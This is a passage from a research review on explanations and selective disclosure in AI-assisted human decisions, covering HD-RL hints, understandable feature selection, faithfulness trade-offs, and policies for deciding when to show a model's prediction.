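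If the hints mainly reveal the language model's answer, stating that answer might help more. The language model trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time, so a person who copied its answers would have beaten the HD-RL group by almost 22 points. Shu and colleagues left out the answer because they worried that people would follow it without thinking. That concern is reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether HD-RL's hints help more than a prediction, only that they help more than other hints or no help, because no group saw only the model's answer.

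The response model also overestimated how useful HD-RL's hints would be. It predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with them, but the actual figure was 63.7% before statistical adjustment. Its prediction for hints trained on simulated people, 55.1%, was exactly right. Overestimates are common when software optimises against an imperfect measure, because training favours the hints that the response model overrates. A designer who uses this method therefore has to test the final explanations on people, as Shu and colleagues did.

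The comparison between conditions is imperfect because volunteers could stop whenever they liked and the website did not offer every condition at the same time, so the groups ranged from 716 to 3,779 decisions. But these problems probably do not explain the whole 8.6-point lead, particularly since a second task gave a similar result.

In that task, people read short speeches from the US Congress and guessed whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers trained a new response model on 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people. In the final test, participants were right 50.7% of the time with no hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained language model that had seen examples of helpful and misleading hints, and 61.7% with HD-RL's hints.

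Neither task included LIME or any other importance scores, so HD-RL has not been compared directly with LIME. Its results also can't be compared with LIME's results from other experiments, because people in those experiments usually saw the model's prediction as well.

### Building the model from features people understand

An explanation can also fail because the reader doesn't know what a feature is. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* by changing the model instead of the explanation. They used one dataset about whether telephone and internet customers would switch provider and another about whether medical measurements showed that a person smoked. About 30 people rated how well they understood each feature.

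For each dataset, the researchers trained two models. The first used the five most informative features. The second used the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the medical data, the second model used age and weight in place of serum creatinine and a liver enzyme.

The change had almost no effect on accuracy. Balanced accuracy was 75.5% with the understandable medical features and 75.4% with the most informative ones, and the two customer models were just as close. The limit of five features may have reduced accuracy more. Models that used all 24 medical features averaged 83.1%, although the researchers trained them with different settings.

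The software then turned SHAP's scores into sentences. One explanation was that a customer would probably switch because of a month-to-month contract, a fibre-optic connection, a lack of technical support and above-average monthly charges. Sixty people compared pairs of explanations and picked the one they understood better. Their estimated chance of picking the explanation with the understandable features was 64.5% for the customer data and 71.5% for the medical data. Another 59 people rated each explanation separately on a scale from 10 to 50, but the average differences were only 1.0 and 0.1 points, and neither was statistically significant.

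None of these people used the explanations to make a decision, so the study measures preference. Preference was a poor guide to accuracy both for Shu and colleagues' hints and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals. Knowing what a feature means is probably necessary for using it well, but it isn't sufficient, because someone can understand "weight" without knowing what it indicates about smoking.

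### How much faithfulness does each method give up?

These methods differ in what they are designed to improve, how much information about people they require, and whether their explanations still describe the model.

| Method | What it optimises | Data needed from people | Does it still describe the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen scores (Li and Yin) | Predicted chance of the target decision | 630 to 1,200 decisions with explanations per task, plus decisions made without the AI | No, apart from the direction of the total |
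| Filtered highlights (Lai and colleagues) | Relevance in people's opinion | Judgements about the words in ten reviews | Mostly, because the greyed-out words stay visible |
| ILIV-SHAP highlights (Guo and colleagues) | Information missing from people's own guesses | Guesses made without the model, and the true prices | As well as SHAP does, because its scores stay on the screen |
| HD-RL (Shu and colleagues) | Predicted chance of a correct decision | 21,263 decisions with hints | No, the hints describe the text |
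| Understandable features (Rossberg and colleagues) | Understandability among informative features | About 30 ratings per feature | As well as SHAP does, because the model itself changes |

Someone who cares only about the accuracy of individual decisions could argue that explanations don't need to be faithful to the model. LIME's scores also describe the model imperfectly, and they often fail to help. If invented scores lead to better decisions, insisting on real ones means accepting more mistakes. Shu and colleagues are open about this priority, and say that explanations play an important role in people's decisions even when they aren't fully faithful.

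But unfaithful scores can make decisions worse, especially for people who have information the model lacks. For example, a loan officer who has heard about an applicant's new job has good reason to overrule a prediction of default that depends mainly on income. If software chooses scores for their effect on a typical person, it might attribute the prediction to debt instead, and the officer would wrongly conclude that the new job makes no difference. The response model can't correct for this because the new job isn't one of its features.

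Invented scores also fail the other people who rely on explanations. A refused applicant might spend months paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses age or sex would learn nothing from scores chosen only for their effect on loan officers.

The filtered highlights and ILIV-SHAP suggest that an explanation can sometimes improve decisions without inventing anything. The software can choose what to emphasise based on how it affects people, as long as the scores still come from the model and the reader can see the rest. Researchers don't yet know how much this restriction reduces the accuracy of people's decisions. To find out, they would have to randomly assign people to see real scores with selective emphasis, freely chosen scores or the prediction alone, using the same cases for each group.

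## When is it better to show nothing?

Showing nothing is better when a prediction or explanation would cause more mistakes than it prevents. Software trained on records of past decisions can recognise some of these cases, and using it made people more accurate in several experiments. But almost all of these experiments tested when to show a model's prediction, not a feature-importance explanation.

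### The value of showing something

Giacchetta and colleagues call this problem *selective disclosure*. The person always sees the basic facts of a case and always makes the decision. The software decides only whether to add some support, such as a model's prediction. For a case *x*, the value of information is

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the chance that a typical decision maker gets the case wrong without the support, and r₁ is the chance that they get it wrong with the support. This value is never negative for an ideal reader, but it can be for real people, because they sometimes follow bad advice.

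Support can also be expensive, as when it comes from a laboratory test, so a budget may limit how often the software can show it. Giacchetta and colleagues proved that the best policy is a *threshold rule*, which shows support in the cases where its value is highest and stops when the budget runs out or the value is no longer positive.

In this invented example, 100 people judge whether each of five emails is fraudulent without a model's prediction, and another 100 judge the same emails with it. The last column shows a separate classifier's confidence for each email.

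| Email | Wrong without prediction | Wrong with prediction | Value | Classifier's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | +30 | 80% |
| B | 40 | 25 | +15 | 90% |
| C | 30 | 20 | +10 | 95% |
| D | 45 | 65 | −20 | 55% |
| E | 10 | 5 | +5 | 70% |

If the software can show only two predictions, it should show those for A and B. The average error rate is then 26%, compared with 35% if it shows none and 27% if it shows all five. If it can show four or more, it should add those for C and E, which lowers the error rate to 23%, but it should never show the prediction for D.

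### Why the estimate needs two groups of people

Nobody can observe the value of information for one person and one case, because someone who has seen the prediction can't judge the email as if they hadn't. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore treat the support like a medical treatment. Some people judge a case without the support, and others judge the same case with it. The difference between the two groups' error rates estimates the value of the information. Both groups must come from the same population, or the difference could reflect who was in each group. The result is an average for that population, so it doesn't give the value for any particular person.

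The estimates for single cases are noisy. In the email data, 300 people each judged 20 emails from a set of 1,000, so each email got about six judgements across both conditions. The software therefore has to learn from similar emails. It estimates how likely an email is to be fraudulent, and how often people misjudge fraudulent and legitimate emails like it, with and without the prediction.

Suppose showing the prediction reduces the share of frauds people miss from 60% to 40%, but raises the share of legitimate emails they wrongly flag from 10% to 20%. If an email has a 60% chance of being fraudulent, showing the prediction cuts the error rate from 40% to 32%. If the chance is only 30%, the error rate rises from 25% to 26%, so the software should show nothing.

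A policy based on estimates of how much support helps can do worse than never showing anything, because the estimates may be too high for harmful support. Giacchetta and colleagues proved a limit on this loss, and the limit shrinks as the estimates improve.

### Results on recorded decisions

The researchers first tested their policy on decisions that people had already made. For each email or image, the software chose whether to show the support, and the researchers looked up how people had answered in that condition. The support for an email was the model's predicted label. The images were noisy photographs from 16 categories, and the support was a short list of categories designed to include the right one about 95% of the time.

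| Share of correct decisions | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Never show support | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Always show support | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Learned policy at its best budget | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The predictions made people less accurate on emails overall, but showing them selectively made people more accurate than showing none. The gain was only two percentage points, or about four of the 200 test emails. It also comes from the best of nine budgets, which allowed predictions on up to 30% of emails. With budgets of 70% or more, the policy did slightly worse than never showing a prediction, so a smaller budget prevented some of the policy's errors on these emails.

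On images, the policy achieved higher accuracy than showing every list, even when it was allowed to show only 70% of them. The image data came from two separate studies, so people weren't randomly assigned to see a list or not, but the two groups seem to have been similarly skilled. People who saw a useless list of all 16 categories were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for people who saw no list.

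A simpler policy shows support on the cases where a classifier is least certain. On emails, this policy's accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and never beat showing nothing. Uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not whether the support would help. In the invented example, this policy would show the predictions for D and E and raise the error rate from 35% to 38%. It also always uses its whole budget, because uncertainty is never negative. On images, where support usually helped, it matched the learned policy only at budgets of 80% or more. The adaptive highlights that Bansal and colleagues tested on beer and book reviews also depended on the model's confidence, and they didn't improve accuracy either.

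### Should the software choose, or the person?

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 new participants, 272 judging emails and 273 judging images. Each person judged 20 items. For half the participants, the learned policy decided when to show support. The others could request it, up to 6 times with a low budget or 14 times with a high one.

| | Emails, own requests | Emails, policy | Images, own requests | Images, policy |
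|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Answers that matched the support | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Times shown, low budget | 3.9 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Times shown, high budget | 6.4 | 9 | 6.0 | 14 |

The policy did significantly better than people's own requests on images (p = 0.025), but not on emails. The gain on images may not show that the policy chose well, because it also gave people far more help. With the high budget, it showed eight more lists per person. In the recorded decisions, showing a list for every image raised accuracy by 8 points, so showing eight more lists at random across 20 images would be expected to add about 3 points, the same as the gap between the two high-budget groups (0.84 and 0.81). The researchers compared their policy with random selection only on recorded decisions. They also discouraged requests by breaking ties for a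 bonus in favour of people who had made fewer.

On emails, people followed unrequested predictions less often than ones they had asked for. If they had adopted every prediction the policy showed them, their accuracy would have been 0.85 instead of 0.82. The researchers suggest that people value information more when they have chosen to see it. Another explanation is that people ask for help when they have no firm opinion and are therefore likely to follow it, whereas the policy also shows predictions to people who have already made up their minds.

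The experiments compared two ways of choosing when to show the support. Neither experiment included a group that always saw it or a group that never did, so we can't tell whether either way was better than showing nothing.

### Showing nothing also sends a message

When the policy withheld a prediction, participants read, "The AI system determined that assistance is not required for this email." They might reasonably have concluded that the email was easy. The policy estimated people's unaided error rate from participants who had no AI, so its estimates are right only if people behave the same when a prediction is withheld as when they have no AI.

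Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. On the conditions that the model tended to misjudge, they made 62% of treatment decisions correctly without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Another group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of those predictions. This restored only part of the lost accuracy, and the group left a patient's condition untreated significantly more often than clinicians working without AI.

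The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction could mean either that the model suspected the condition or that it didn't. Some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. The software also hid every wrong prediction, which it identified using the correct diagnoses. A real system would miss some, so it would probably protect clinicians less.

Withholding some advice also affects how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only sometimes. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice, and kept the quality of the advice the same. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it came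 only sometimes, apparently because weighing every recommendation against their own judgement had been tiring. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. A policy that suits a hospital's senior doctors might therefore work badly for its trainees, even if both groups see the same predictions.

### Waiting for the person's first answer

Software can better choose when to show advice if it first gets the person's own estimate. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Each worker gave a first estimate for 50 defendants. The software, trained on 6,250 predictions by earlier participants, then showed an algorithm's estimate only if that estimate was likely to be more accurate than the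 worker's.

The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| When the worker saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Adopted it exactly when it differed from their own |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

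The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate for 37% of defendants, and this was a small but statistically significant improvement over always showing it. The last row is an upper limit, because achieving that result requires knowing what each defendant went on to do.

Noti and Chen also found that, among workers who saw the estimate at random times, those who saw it less often followed it more. They call this a *scarcity effect*. It doesn't contradict the email experiment, because that experiment compared requested with unrequested advice, not rare with frequent advice. Both results show that a person's response depends on more than the case in front of them, which makes the value of information harder to estimate by looking at each decision separately.

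Workers with the learned policy had a higher average score, but they more often underestimated the risk of defendants who broke their terms. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, they wrongly classed 51.4% of these defendants as low risk, compared with 41.8% for workers who always saw the algorithm's estimate. They also wrongly classed fewer of the other defendants as high risk, 22.9% instead of 38.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a court weighs the two mistakes.

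Noti and Chen's policy is based on whether the algorithm is likely to be more accurate than the person. The value of advice also depends on what the person would do with it. If the person ignores a better estimate, showing it has no value and uses up part of the budget.

### Learning what suits each person

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about its user. It tries different kinds of support and records whether the person then answers correctly. For each new case, one version finds the most similar cases that person has judged and picks the kind of support that led to the fewest errors, while still trying the others occasionally.

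In an experiment where 30 people identified animals in photographs, Modiste chose between showing no help, a model's prediction and the opinions of several human labellers. By the end, its users made significantly fewer errors than people who always got the same kind of help. But the researchers had designed the task so that the model and the labellers were unreliable on different animals, which made choosing between them unusually valuable. In a second experiment, 50 people answered exam-style questions with or without a language model's answer. Modiste's users did no better than people who always saw the model's answer, because most people benefited from it on most questions.

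Modiste requires the right answer soon after each decision. A training exercise can provide it, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Modiste could also be used to choose between kinds of explanation, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test any explanations.

### Policies that include explanations

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each choice, the software could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed a recommendation and an explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations as single sentences, for example that pilates supports flexibility goals.

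Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records to train software to choose the actions that earn the highest reward. Here the records came from 142 people who had received the four kinds of help largely at random. The software sorted situations into 64 types by the subject of the question, the person's knowledge, their need for cognition, and whether the AI was right. For each type, the policy trained for accuracy picked the kind of help that had led to the most correct answers.

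In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this policy made participants significantly more accurate than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In each experiment, one group was also more accurate than the AI. In the first, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

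The policy's input included whether the AI was wrong, information that no real system would have. It mostly gave no help when the AI was wrong and a recommendation with an explanation when it was right. The experiments therefore show how much people could gain if software could identify the AI's mistakes, but they don't show that it can. For people low in need for cognition, the policy sometimes offered the button instead of no help. This was nearly the same as giving no help, because these people had clicked the button only 21% of the time.

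In the first experiment, hiding the recommendation but keeping the explanation led to significantly more overreliance than the other kinds of help. In the second, this was true for people low in need for cognition, although they also learned more about exercise. A sentence praising running makes it obvious which set the AI recommends, so people can still follow the advice when the recommendation is hidden. Highlighted words could have the same effect if their colours show which answer they support.

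None of these policies used importance scores such as LIME's or SHAP's, but the threshold rule could apply to such scores without changes. Researchers would show some people a prediction alone and others the same prediction with LIME's highlights, then train software to find the cases where the highlights reduce errors. The rule would show all of the highlights or none, whereas a highlighting policy chooses which features to show.

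Selecting when to show highlights would help only if they improve some decisions and harm others. This is plausible, since explanations in several experiments made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But if highlights hardly change people's decisions, selecting when to show them makes little difference. Giacchetta and colleagues found this when they lengthened the lists of categories shown with their images. About a third of the images then came with all 16 categories, and no policy did clearly better than always showing the list.
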